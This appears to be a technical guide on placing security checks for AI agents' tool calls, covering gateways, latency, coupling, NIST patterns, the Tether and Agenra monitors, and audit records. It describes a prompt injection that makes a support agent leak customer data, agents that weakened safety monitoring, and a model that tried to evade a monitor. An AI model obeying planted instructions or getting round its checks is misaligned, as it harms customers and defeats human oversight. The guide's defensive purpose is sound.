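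These steps differ from the response to an outage. Google and Cloudflare wanted their systems running again as fast as possible, and restarting them helped. But an agency that only restarted or upgraded a compromised Cisco device would have put the attackers' code back into service. The time scales also differ. Cloudflare's first automated test detected its outage within minutes, whereas Cisco assessed that the same attackers had been able to alter the devices' memory since at least 2024.

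In 2026, CISA issued a second directive, for Cisco software that manages the connections between an organization's sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reports that the main flaw could give an outsider administrative access and had the maximum severity score of 10. Both directives show that attackers consider shared checkpoints worth attacking, though neither concerns agents. They don't show how often gateways are compromised, because CISA issues such orders only in serious cases.

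The shop can't rule out a takeover, so it should limit what a captured gateway could do. The payment provider may offer a key that can only refund past purchases to the card that paid for them. It also helps if the refund service itself checks the customer's signed token and the running total. An attacker at the gateway could then misuse tokens that passed through it, but could not invent a customer or exceed the limit on an order. This works only if the gateway neither signs the tokens nor supplies the refund service's rules.

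The shop could also run two gateways, one for tools that only read data and another for tools that move money or send messages. If the two run on separate machines, a flaw in how the first handles a document format would not expose the payment key. A bad release of the software they share could still affect both, so the shop should update them on different days.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's hands

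Agents, like attackers, might alter a checkpoint or find it misconfigured. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet. In October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

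Both cases are reasons to give an agent no authority over the controls that check it. The support agent's credentials should not let it edit the gateway's rules, restart the gateway, change the firewall or publish a new version of the software. The shop also has to consider indirect routes. For example, a maintenance agent that can restart any service that returns too many errors can restart the gateway. If the gateway starts in log-only mode by default, that restart turns off enforcement for every other agent. The gateway should therefore start in enforcing mode, and only a person using an account that no agent can access should be able to change that.

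## How much time the checks add

A check makes the agent wait, and the wait has up to five parts. The call travels to the check and then on to the tool. The checking software parses the call, turning bytes into fields such as the tool's name and the refund amount. It may have to fetch facts, such as the caller's identity or the total already refunded on the order. Then it evaluates the rule, and for some calls it waits for a person's approval.

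If an agent makes n calls one after another, the delays add up:

```
added delay = sum over all n calls of
              (network + parsing + facts + rule + person)
```

If the checks add the same delay d to each of n calls made one after another, they add n × d in total. If the agent makes several calls at once, the delays overlap and the agent waits only for the slowest call.

### What each part costs

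Evaluating a rule is usually fast. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) took 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds to evaluate its policy and write two encrypted database records. Fetching the facts a rule needs takes longer because they are often on another machine. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), access control added about 19 milliseconds to each search in a system shared by several customers. Evaluating the rule took less than 1 millisecond, finding the right customer's data took 5, and a round trip to the server that authenticates callers took the other 14.

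Network delay depends on distance. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports a measured 0.39 milliseconds for an MCP call over HTTP within one machine. Its modelled figures for a remote server in the same cloud region are 30 milliseconds directly and 62 through a proxy, so the proxy adds about 32 milliseconds. That looks high next to PayPal's median of 4 milliseconds for its whole gateway.

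Waiting for a person to approve a call adds the most variable delay. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. For Codex, they could separate the time a tool spent running from the rest of the call, which took a median of 0.13 seconds but at least 10 seconds in the slowest 1% of calls. They suspect that the slow calls were commands waiting for approval. Even the median is about 30 times PayPal's 4 milliseconds, so a harness can add far more delay than a gateway.

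Suppose the support agent makes 40 calls in a row to sort out a complicated order:

| Check | Extra time per call | Over 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Local rule with all the facts at hand | 0.03 ms | 0.001 s |
| Gateway at PayPal's median | 4 ms | 0.16 s |
| Rule that needs facts from other servers | 19 ms | 0.76 s |
| Remote proxy (modelled) | 32 ms | 1.3 s |
| Question to a language model (assumed) | 800 ms | 32 s |

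The 800 milliseconds is an assumed time for a model to read the call and write a short verdict. A single human approval can take longer than all 40 of those checks. In the coding sessions, developers took a median of 1.4 minutes to send the agent their next message, and a manager might take as long to approve a refund.

### What service meshes add

Service meshes have the longest record of measurements, though the results depend heavily on the test. Istio's *Sidecar or ambient?* lists these latencies:

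| Mode | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecars | 0.63 ms | 0.88 ms |
| Ambient, connection-level work only | 0.16 ms | 0.20 ms |
| Ambient with a waypoint | 0.40 ms | 0.50 ms |

The sidecar figure is higher than the waypoint figure partly because each request goes through two sidecars, one at each end, but only one waypoint.

These are Istio's current published figures, but they date from about version 1.22, released in 2024. For version 1.21, Istio reported 0.25 milliseconds at the 99th percentile for two sidecars. Sidecars are unlikely to have become three times slower in one release, so the test probably changed. Istio says its tests of version 1.24 used five dedicated servers, encrypted connections and 1 KB requests. The load was light, with 500 to 1,500 requests a second over four client connections.

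In *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks*, Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024) tested a heavier load, sending 3,200 requests a second over 1,600 connections to a server that took 200 milliseconds to answer. Istio's sidecars added 380 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, more than 400 times the figure in Istio's table, while ambient mode added about 20 milliseconds. Part of that difference arose because the sidecars also read every web request, while ambient mode only encrypted and forwarded connections.

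Percentages can also make a small delay look large. *MANATEE* (2026) reports that Istio's sidecars increased latency by 60 to 75% in its tests, but the increase was well below 1 millisecond.

### Why reading a request costs more than forwarding it

A connection-level proxy copies bytes from one connection to another without interpreting them. A proxy that applies rules to requests has to find where each request begins and ends, decode its headers and sometimes its body, compare the fields with the rules, and write the request out again. The service behind the proxy then parses the request again.

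*Dissecting Overheads of Service Mesh Sidecars* (Zhu, She and colleagues, 2023) measured this difference inside Envoy, using 100-byte messages at 30,000 requests a second. A sidecar that only forwarded the connection added 41 microseconds (0.041 milliseconds). One that read HTTP added 165 microseconds, including 122 for parsing. The software is now several years old, so the proportions are more useful than the exact times.

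In the same experiments, the delay also depended on what the proxy did with a request after parsing it. A built-in rate limit added only 8 microseconds, but copying the traffic to a file added 156, nearly doubling the sidecar's delay. A gateway that writes full records of every call may therefore spend more time writing them than checking rules.

The newest comparison, from August 2026, showed much the same pattern. Mostafaei and Van Liempd ran a train-booking application on one eight-core machine, at up to 200 requests a second. When Cilium had to read requests instead of only forwarding connections, latency roughly tripled, and parsing accounted for 62 to 77% of the increase. Their library avoids this extra parsing by using the request the application has already parsed. Because everything ran on one machine, the results exclude network delay between machines. The application's database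 also became a bottleneck above 100 requests a second, so the results at higher loads are a poor measure of the meshes.

An MCP gateway also pays for this parsing whenever a rule needs the body of a call, as the shop's refund limit usually does.

### Slow calls and queues

An agent that makes many calls is likely to encounter at least one slow check. If 1% of checks are slow, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 40 is slow is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. If 5% are slow, the chance is 87%. The median check time is therefore a poor predictor of how long a whole task will take.

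*Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter whose first stage settles about 90% of requests, with a median time of 53 milliseconds. The rest need a second stage and take about 570 milliseconds in all. Over 40 calls, about 36 would be fast, adding 1.9 seconds in total, and four would be slow, adding 2.3 seconds. The slow calls would therefore cause more than half of the 4.2-second delay. Multiplying the median by 40 would give only 2.1 seconds. The tests left out bursts of traffic and newly started machines, both of which would make the slow calls slower.

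Queues also cause slow calls. According to Istio, Envoy collects its measurements after it has sent a response, so the work does not delay that request. But it keeps the worker thread busy, and the next request has to wait. These waits build up at busy times, so the shop should test its gateway at the load it expects on its busiest day.

### Remembered answers and withdrawn permission

A gateway can save time by caching a decision, which means reusing it for a set period. But if somebody withdraws an agent's permission during that period, the agent can keep making calls until the cached decision expires. If the gateway caches decisions for 60 seconds and the agent makes two calls a second, up to 120 calls can run after the withdrawal.

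If each check would otherwise take 19 milliseconds, the cache saves that agent about 2.3 seconds of waiting a minute. That may be worthwhile for order lookups, where a late refusal does little harm. It isn't worthwhile for refunds, because the agent could issue 120 refunds of 180 pounds each, a total of 21,600 pounds, before the refusal takes effect.

Several caches in a row make the delay longer. Suppose the policy engine also caches each caller's role for 60 seconds. The gateway could query the engine just before that copy expires and then cache the outdated approval for another minute, so up to 240 calls could run over the two minutes.

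A signed token also works like a cache, because it records what was true when it was issued. Sasidharan and colleagues have PayPal's gateway verify certain tokens locally, without contacting the service that issued them. They also limit how long each token lasts. If a gateway relied only on a token valid for an hour, it could let through up to 7,200 calls, at two a second, after the shop dismissed the token's holder.

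The gateway can safely cache facts that rarely change, such as an order's owner, but not the total already refunded.

Another option is to send out rule changes as they happen instead of on a timer. In Mostafaei and Van Liempd's design, the control plane keeps a connection open to each copy of the library and sends it new rules with a version number. Each copy confirms when it has installed them. Until it has confirmed the current version, requests go through Cilium's proxy instead of directly to the library's check. This shortens the gap without a fresh query for every request, but the control plane has to keep track of every copy.

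### Are central gateways too slow for agents?

For most agents, the checks add little time. In the coding sessions that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds to produce its next step, and more than 20 seconds in a tenth of cases. A gateway that adds 4 milliseconds lengthens the median step by less than 0.1%. It would lengthen a half-second model call, the low end of the range Uppala gives, by 0.8%.

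*Cartograph* (2026) reports a similar overhead for an MCP gateway, about 5 milliseconds or 0.8% of a call. The percentage is this low because every call in the test also started a new server process and made a new connection, which took about 650 milliseconds. The test had only ten trials.

Either the model or the tools can take up most of an agent's running time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71 to 98% of running time to the model across its benchmarks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes applications where tools take longer, including one that spent over 70% of its time operating a simulated desktop. A check that adds a few milliseconds matters little in either case. The delay matters more when an agent writes a script that calls tools in a loop, because the model doesn't run between calls. Checking a thousand quick lookups at 4 milliseconds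 each would add 4 seconds.

A gateway can affect speed far more through the list of tools it gives the model. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, compared seven MCP gateways. Four, including AgentCore and agentgateway, gave the model every tool at once by default. The other three gave it a way to search for tools. The researchers then added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, the average results were:

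| | Full list | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, no extra tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 extra tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per model step, no extra tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per model step, 1,500 extra tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |

Searching for tools takes extra steps, so it is slower than giving the model the full list when there are few tools. The full list became slower somewhere between 500 and 1,000 extra tools, because the model had to process all of it at every step. An agent connected directly to the same tools would also have to process a long list, so centralizing the check doesn't cause this delay. A gateway that hides tools an agent isn't allowed to use could save time. The results come from a single run of each task, so small differences between gateways mean little.

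### Where the delay does matter

Distance can make a gateway slow even if its software is fast. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and London is about 17,000 kilometres from Sydney. If the agent and the refund service were both in London and the gateway was in Sydney, each call and its result would travel a total of at least 68,000 kilometres, which would take at least 340 milliseconds. Forty calls would take at least an extra 13.6 seconds. A copy of the gateway in London would remove most of that delay, but the shop would then have to keep the copies' rules and refund totals consistent.

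In a phone conversation, the customer hears any delay as silence. Three gateway checks at 4 milliseconds each would go unnoticed, but three model-based checks at the assumed 800 milliseconds each would add 2.4 seconds. Checking the speech is harder, because a filter that needs a whole sentence must hold the audio until the sentence ends. PayPal's gateway forwards audio as it arrives.

Checks can also slow streamed text. Claude models in the coding sessions produced a median of about 47 tokens a second, or one every 21 milliseconds. A 4-millisecond check on each token could keep up. With a 53-millisecond filter that handled tokens one at a time, a 2,000-token answer would take 106 seconds instead of 43. Checking larger pieces of text reduces the number of checks but makes the reader wait longer for each piece.

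Model-based checks are the most common cause of slow gateways, and they limit how many agents can share one. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that each check by a 7-billion-parameter model takes 358 milliseconds, or about 2.8 checks a second. That is enough for one agent. But if 40 agents each made a call every ten seconds, four calls would arrive each second, and the queue would keep growing until some agents stopped or the operator added another copy of the model.

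The shop can avoid most of this delay by applying fixed rules first and using a model only where the rules aren't enough, such as checking whether an email reveals another customer's details. If only three of the 40 calls need a model-based check, those checks add 2.4 seconds instead of 32.

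## What each checkpoint knows and what it ties together

A check can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule uses. Each fact about a tool also makes the check depend on that tool. Engineers call this coupling, which means that a change to one component forces a change to the other.

Suppose the refund tool's team renames the argument "amount_pence" to "amount". If the 200-pound limit is in the refund service's code, the same programmer can update the check in the same release. If the limit is in a gateway rule, the rule still refers to the old name and fails. Because Cedar skips rules that fail, a "permit" rule would then stop every refund, and a "forbid" rule would stop none.

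### Coupling in code, in data and between teams

The renamed argument is coupling in code, and somebody will notice quickly if refunds stop. Coupling in data is harder to spot. If the argument is already called "amount" and the team changes its unit from pence to pounds, the gateway's rule still compares the number with 20,000. It now permits refunds of up to 20,000 pounds, and no component reports an error.

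Teams are coupled when one has to wait for another. The refund team can't release its change until the gateway team has changed the rule, and both changes have to take effect together unless the rule accepts both versions for a while. If 20 tool teams each make one such change a quarter, the gateway team has to coordinate 80 a year.

The dependence grows with the detail of the rule:

| What the check tests | What it depends on | A change that breaks it |
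|---|---|---|
| Which tool the agent calls | The tool's name | The team splits the tool in two |
| The refund amount | The argument's name, type and unit | The tool switches from pence to pounds |
| The total refunded on the order | The refund records | The service stores partial refunds somewhere new |
| Every field in the tool's reply | The full format of the reply | The team adds a field |

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) describes the extra work that the checks in the last row require. Checking a whole request takes one authorization decision, and checking each field of the reply adds one more per field, so a reply with five fields needs six. Developers also have to keep the permissions for each field up to date, and fields change regularly, while the purpose of an interface rarely does. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore expect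 such detailed checks only in the riskiest situations and at sophisticated organizations.

The guide manages the coupling with a machine-readable description of each interface, which the tool's team writes and the gateway enforces. For example, the description might require an amount to be positive and below 2 million. The gateway still depends on the tool, but the team that changes the tool is now also responsible for updating the description.

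*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits' announcement of a proxy for MCP servers, describes another approach. The proxy stores each tool's description and parameters when the user first approves the server. If either changes, the proxy blocks the tool until the user approves the new version. Its main purpose is to keep planted instructions out of the model's context, but it would also catch the renamed argument. However, some vendors change their servers often, and users who face too many approvals stop reading them. For such servers, Trail of Bits suggests central review by security engineers, which makes every tool update wait for another team.

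### Three gateway patterns in NIST SP 800-228

NIST published Chandramouli and Butcher's guide as SP 800-228 in June 2025 and updated it in March 2026. It covers programming interfaces in general, including tools that agents call over a network, and compares three patterns:

- **Centralized:** one shared gateway protects every interface. Even a request from one internal service to another goes through it.
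- **Hybrid:** a shared gateway does the work that is the same for everyone, such as authentication, routing and rate limits. Each application's team handles authorization and validates requests, in the application or in a component it owns.
- **Distributed:** each application has its own gateway, often beside every service instance, which does all the checking. A service mesh is the usual way to build this.

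The guide's advantages and disadvantages line up as follows:

| | Centralized | Hybrid | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-fate outages | One failure stops every interface | Fewer, because the most error-prone work moves out | Only the load balancer is shared |
| Noisy neighbours | One team's traffic or bad settings can slow or crash the gateway for all | Mostly gone | None |
| Speed of change | Slow | Faster | Fastest |
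| Cost attribution | Hard to say which team caused which cost | Better, but the shared part remains hard to divide | Straightforward |
| Cached decisions | Few requests find one | Few requests find one | Usually more, but the system makes more checks overall |
| Consistent enforcement | Easy to monitor and audit at one point | Harder, because the work is split | Hard without central configuration and uniform records |
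| Work for application teams | Least | More | Most |
| Bypass | An attacker inside the network may avoid the gateway | The enforcing component may be avoided | None listed |

One team's faulty settings can crash a shared gateway, so companies review each change for its effect on everybody else, and the reviews slow every team down. Caching also becomes less effective. A load balancer spreads requests over many copies of the gateway, which spread them again over many copies of the service, so a caller's next request often reaches a copy that has no stored decision about that caller.

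Chandramouli and Butcher conclude that all three patterns can deliver every control they recommend, and that many organizations use a mixture. So the choice depends mostly on running costs, outages and how teams work. They still strongly recommend the distributed pattern to organizations that put security first, because it fits zero trust best. They add in a footnote that the other two patterns fall short of an authorization recommendation in an earlier NIST guide, since an attacker may bypass the gateway. To guard against this, a service can accept traffic only from the gateway and also require proof that the gateway handled the request.

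The empty entry under bypass looks too generous, because SP 800-233, by the same two writers and Callaghan, gives sidecars a moderate score for bypass. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells service-mesh software, so he has a commercial interest in the pattern the guide favours. The trade-offs are standard engineering, though, and don't depend on his employer.

For the shop's refunds, the hybrid pattern has the least harmful coupling. The gateway needs only the caller's identity and the tool's name, which rarely change, and the refund service applies the rules that use order records.

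### A rule about two calls

Some rules can't go in any one tool, because they concern what happens between calls. Suppose the shop forbids its agents to send customer data to outsiders. The support agent is allowed to read customer records and to email couriers about lost parcels. A courier's message contains a planted instruction to send the phone numbers of the last 50 customers. The agent reads the records and then emails the numbers.

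A stateless gateway, which judges each call only by its content and caller, would allow both the customer-record lookup and the email. It could scan the email for phone numbers, but the agent might write the digits as words. Per-tool checks fail because the customer-record service must allow or deny the lookup before the email exists, and the email service receives text with no record of where it came from.

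The email service could query the customer-record service to find out what the agent has read. That would couple the two services, and every other tool that returns private data would need a similar connection. With 20 tools, data can go from one tool to another in 380 ways. If one component keeps the history for all of them, each tool needs only one connection. Rules about sequences are therefore a stronger argument for a central component than the refund limit is.

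AgentCore's temporal policies are one such component. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar gives the same request the same answer whatever happened before, which makes its rules easy to audit but leaves sequences out of reach. Dogwood, the language behind the temporal policies, builds on Cedar and adds conditions on earlier events, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. A rule for the shop might look like this:

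```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when {
  !(context.input.recipient like "*@shop.example")
} when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"read_customer"::response{}
};
```

This stops the leak, but it also stops nearly all the agent's other emails. The support agent reads a customer's record in almost every conversation, and after that it could no longer email the customer or ask a courier about a parcel. The history shows that the agent read a record, but not whether the email contains anything from it.

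### Tether and labels that follow the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks the data itself. The system, developed mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, monitors coding agents that run shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It then translates the recorded calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

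Tether's state has three parts: a label for each file, network address or other resource, a label for the agent's working memory, and the agent's privilege level. Labels for confidentiality run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a second set records whether data is trusted. If ⊔ means "the more sensitive of the two", and labels on folders are left aside, the main rules for confidentiality are:

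```
read file r:       memory   = memory ⊔ label(r)
write file r:      label(r) = label(r) ⊔ memory
copy file a to b:  label(b) = label(a)
upload file a:     allow only if memory ⊔ label(a) is Public
```

Suppose the agent uploads a file called "draft" to a courier's site, overwrites it with the customer list, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the draft now carries the customer list's Sensitive label. It would still refuse if the agent first copied the list through five temporary files, since each copy keeps the label.

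Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved several general properties. A refusal leaves the state unchanged, rule order has no effect, and no added permission can override a required policy. For the policy in their tests, they also proved seven guarantees that hold for any number of actions. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's memory if none is there when the run starts.

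These proofs concern the translated actions and assume that the translation misses nothing and that the operating system, the tracing software and the proxy work correctly. To test the translation, the researchers generated random chains of file operations and had a language model try to get around the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed. Coupling in data remains because somebody also has to label the files. If a colleague saves a second customer list under a new name and no labelling rule covers it, Tether treats it as Public.

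The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, some of them with a hidden harmful task. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with the auto mode of Claude Code, in which a language model reviews the agent's commands:

| | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
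| Auto mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The test includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, so it excludes runs with background programs or database queries. Tether can block such actions outright but can't follow data through them. The test also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent may edit. The researchers count 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other as needing a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. They refined the shared policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it may do worse on new tasks. Most of Tether's lead came from one benchmark. On the other, auto mode with the policy blocked 143 of 145 attacks and 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0% of harmless runs.

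Even a 4.7% false alarm rate can be a burden. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it blocks.

Tether would not solve the shop's email problem either. Once the agent has read a customer's record, its memory is labeled Sensitive, and none of the 11 actions lowers that label. After that, the agent could not send anything to an outside address, just as under the Dogwood rule.

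### Typed tools and a general shell tool

How useful a history is depends on the tools that produce it. Sistla and colleagues compare an agent copying a file with a typed tool and with a general shell tool. The typed tool has a fixed purpose and named arguments, here a source and a destination, while the shell tool accepts any command as text.

With the typed tool, a Dogwood rule can forbid uploading a file if an earlier call copied the customer list to it. The rule misses the upload if the agent copies the list to a temporary file first, so the shop needs another rule for two copies and one more for each longer chain. If m tools can copy data and the rules must cover chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is m + m² + … + mᵏ. With three such tools and chains of up to four copies, there are 120 patterns.

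With the shell tool, the history contains only command text. Dogwood can only match a past command exactly or match any command at all. A rule that matches `cp customers.csv draft.txt` therefore misses `cat customers.csv > draft.txt`, which does the same thing. AWS's agent sandbox, Strands Box, narrows this gap by recording which files each command reads and writes, but only for commands built into its own shell. This comparison is based on the design of the languages. Sistla and colleagues could not run Dogwood with Strands Box on the benchmarks because the Strands Box shell doesn't support arbitrary programs.

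The typed tool gives the check better information, but the rule then depends on the names of the tool and its arguments. Tether doesn't need those names because `cp`, `cat` and a script all use system calls, which change far less often than tools do. However, it has to guess how data moves between files. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. Of its 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands, such as a text search of the whole disk, that opened files marked sensitive or secret even though the agent might not have used their contents.

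### Agenra and permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) keeps a more precise history by relying on typed tools. In its main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. Each tool result stays in a store, and the agent passes other tools a handle, a short reference that Agenra resolves, instead of the text itself. Agenra can therefore record where each value came from and label it separately.

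Its state includes these labels and origins, the order of earlier calls, any addresses found through an approved lookup, and how much of each permission the agent has used. The email goes out only if its body came from the tool that removes private fields, its recipient matches the address in the company directory, and the agent hasn't already tried to send it, since even a failed attempt uses up the permission.

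This comes closer to what the shop needs. The agent can read a customer's record and still send a message, as long as a trusted tool produced it. But the model can't write the message itself, which would be a serious restriction in customer support.

Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that a permitted call's arguments have the required origins and that no permission exceeds its limit. The proofs cover the component that checks calls while the agent runs, and assume one call at a time. The company still has to trust the Python code around that component, the tools' descriptions of their own effects, the directory, and the tool that removes private fields. If that tool leaves a phone number in, Agenra will still label the result Public.

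The authors also found that permissions which run out couple the policy to the agent's workflows. Suppose an agent has two permissions, and each call uses the first one that fits. At first, one permission covers a single deletion of file B and the next a single deletion of file A. Somebody then widens the first to cover either file:

| | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Allowed | Refused |
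| After the change | Refused | Allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission, and none remains for B. The administrator only added a right, but this broke a legitimate task and permitted a forbidden one. Agenra checks for broken tasks by trying to prove that the new policy still allows every sequence the old one did. Of 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that lost one. It also approved a real change in which an open-source app builder raised a limit on free messages from five to ten. Checking an accepted change took about 0.07 to 0.14 seconds.

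An approved change can still be unsafe. Raising Alice's limit from one email to two preserves every workflow but allows a second email. Finding such problems requires searching through possible sequences of events, and the search time rises steeply as the sequences get longer. In the report example, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds.

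There is less evidence from live agents. In fixed attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it, but a simple hand-written guard worked equally well. With or without a guard, the attacks also disrupted the legitimate work, which Qwen finished in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10. The policy in those trials lacked the rule about the body's origin. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, the policy allowed five whose text came from the wrong tool. Agenra refused those five after someone added the missing rule.

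### The objection that gateways lack context

Security Boulevard's *Why MCP Gateways are a Bad Idea (and What to Do Instead)* argues that a gateway receives each call without the user's request, the agent's goal or the earlier calls in the session, so it can't tell a normal sequence of calls from data theft. The article recommends hooks in the agent's harness, where all of this information is available.

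The objection combines several kinds of context. A gateway can get the user's identity from a signed token. It can also use a record of earlier calls if it keeps one, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes. AWS sells AgentCore and has an interest in saying so, but the published language shows that the feature exists, though it is limited to one session and 24 hours. Tether and Agenra go further and track where data came from, without using the conversation. They aren't ordinary network gateways, though, since Tether controls the machine where commands run and Agenra handles every value that passes between tools.

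The objection holds for the conversation itself. Trail of Bits says its proxy can't check whether a call matches the user's intentions because it lacks the full conversation history. The proxy could request the conversation from the model, but Trail of Bits rejects this because it would defeat a protection MCP is meant to provide. A company that wants such a check has to build it into the agent's application.

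Dumbris (2026), in *Why MCP Gateways and Runtime Hooks Are Complementary, Not Competing*, accepts that gateways have less context than hooks but still defends them. His post promotes a gateway, MCPProxy, so his interest is on the gateway side. He is still right that hooks are coupled to agent frameworks, since each framework needs its own version of every hook. A hook may also have a record of only its own agent's actions. If the support agent saves customer data to a shared file and a marketing agent emails it, neither agent's hook would then have a record of both steps.

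A checkpoint that sees the conversation can still make a bad decision. The conversation can contain the attacker's text, and in Sistla and colleagues' tests, auto mode missed attacks when the harmful commands were hidden inside scripts. For the shop, using the conversation is worth the extra coupling when the fact it needs is recorded nowhere else, such as the customer's agreement to a refund.

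## Audit records and human oversight

The facts that a check uses to decide on a refund are lost unless some component records them. An auditor who asks months later why an agent refunded 180 pounds on order 4417 can find out only from those records. Human oversight is a separate job that involves stopping, holding or undoing an agent's work while it still matters, and it depends more on working controls than on good records.

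### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs five things from the records:

- Completeness: every refund and every refused attempt has an entry.
- Meaning: the entry gives the order, the amount and whether the money moved.
- Attribution: it identifies the agent, the customer and the task.
- Integrity: nobody can change or delete it unnoticed.
- Reasons: it gives the rule, the rule's version and the facts at the moment of decision.

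The scores below run from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). They are judgments based on how each design usually works, not measurements.

| | Gateway | Per-tool checks | Policy engine | Local proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2: every call that crosses it | 2: every caller of the tool, if its team added logging | 1: only the questions it receives | 2: network requests to the service, but no local actions |
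| Meaning | 2: tool and arguments, but often not the final outcome | 3: the whole transaction | 1: the request as another component described it | 1: often just the service, method and address |
| Attribution | 3: can label all of a task's calls, across tools | 1: the caller of one tool | 2: whichever customer and agent the request names | 2: proof of which program called, but rarely of the task |
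| Integrity | 2: outside the agent's reach, but one break-in exposes every entry | 1: each team can edit its own log | 2: separate from the tools, if it runs as its own service | 1: a hijacked service may reach the proxy beside it |
| Reasons | 2: rule and verdict, but often not the order's history | 2: all the facts, but the rule is in the code | 3: rule, facts and verdict together | 2: the rule, if the entry includes its version |

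Adding up the columns would be misleading, because strength in one row doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a refund has no entry, perfect explanations of 400 others don't help anyone investigate it. For refunds, the shop should treat the refund service's log as the main record, since it covers scripts and staff as well as agents. The policy engine can add the reasons, and the gateway a label that links the refund to the rest of the task.

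The integrity scores are the easiest to raise. Each component can send its entries directly to a separate store that lets it add entries but not change them. The store can also include a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the latest entries would leave a shorter chain that still looks valid, so the shop should regularly save the newest fingerprint somewhere else.

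### Why ordinary logs can't separate tasks

Attribution gets difficult when an agent works on several tasks at once. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) studied this problem at Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco. They use "delegation" to mean the authority that a person or service gives an agent for a task. One delegation can cover many tool calls, last for hours and extend to sub-agents.

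Companies usually try to reconstruct agents' work from logs and traces. A trace is an identifier that links a request to the calls it causes. Mishra and Sharad proved that logs and traces can't, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to.

Take any log with at least two events, and suppose that two delegations were active. Assign some events to the first delegation and the rest to the second, then assign them in a different way. If E stands for the events, C for the causal links between them, A for their other recorded attributes and R for the assignment, the logging system F gives the same output both times:

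```
F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A) = F(E, C, A, R′)     although R ≠ R′
```

The output doesn't contain R, so no analysis of the log alone can recover R. The proof is correct, but it treats every assignment as possible, and real logs often contain clues that rule some out. If only one conversation concerned order 4417, a refund on that order almost certainly came from that conversation. The result matters more for actions without such clues, such as two searches of the same courier's website.

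Mishra and Sharad illustrate the proof with six events from an agent that uses Google Drive, Slack and Confluence:

| Event | Trace | Delegation, grouped by trace | Delegation, another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a file in Drive | A | First | First |
| 2. Read from Slack | B | Second | Second |
| 3. Read another file in Drive | A | First | First |
| 4. Read a page in Confluence | B | Second | Second |
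| 5. Post a message in Slack | B | Second | First |
| 6. Write a file in Drive | A | First | First |

The paper mistakenly offers grouping by tool as an alternative to grouping by trace. The two groupings are identical, because the three Drive events in the first delegation are exactly the three events in trace A, and the other events fall in the second delegation either way. The last column gives an alternative that does differ. The agent may have read the Drive files to write the Slack post, and the log would look the same. The paper's general proof doesn't depend on this example.

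In a second example from the paper, everything works as intended, and five actions in a document tool and Slack each have their own trace. An investigator would see one task when grouping the actions by time, two when grouping by tool and five when grouping by trace.

### A record that names the delegation

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the action happens. In their format, the record of the refund could look like this:

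```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T14:02:11Z",
  "event_id": "e-90214",
  "delegation_id": "del-58c1",
  "principal": { "user_id": "c-1093" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "support-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "refund-service", "operation": "issue_refund" },
  "action": { "semantic": "invoke", "outcome": "success" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4417" }
}
```

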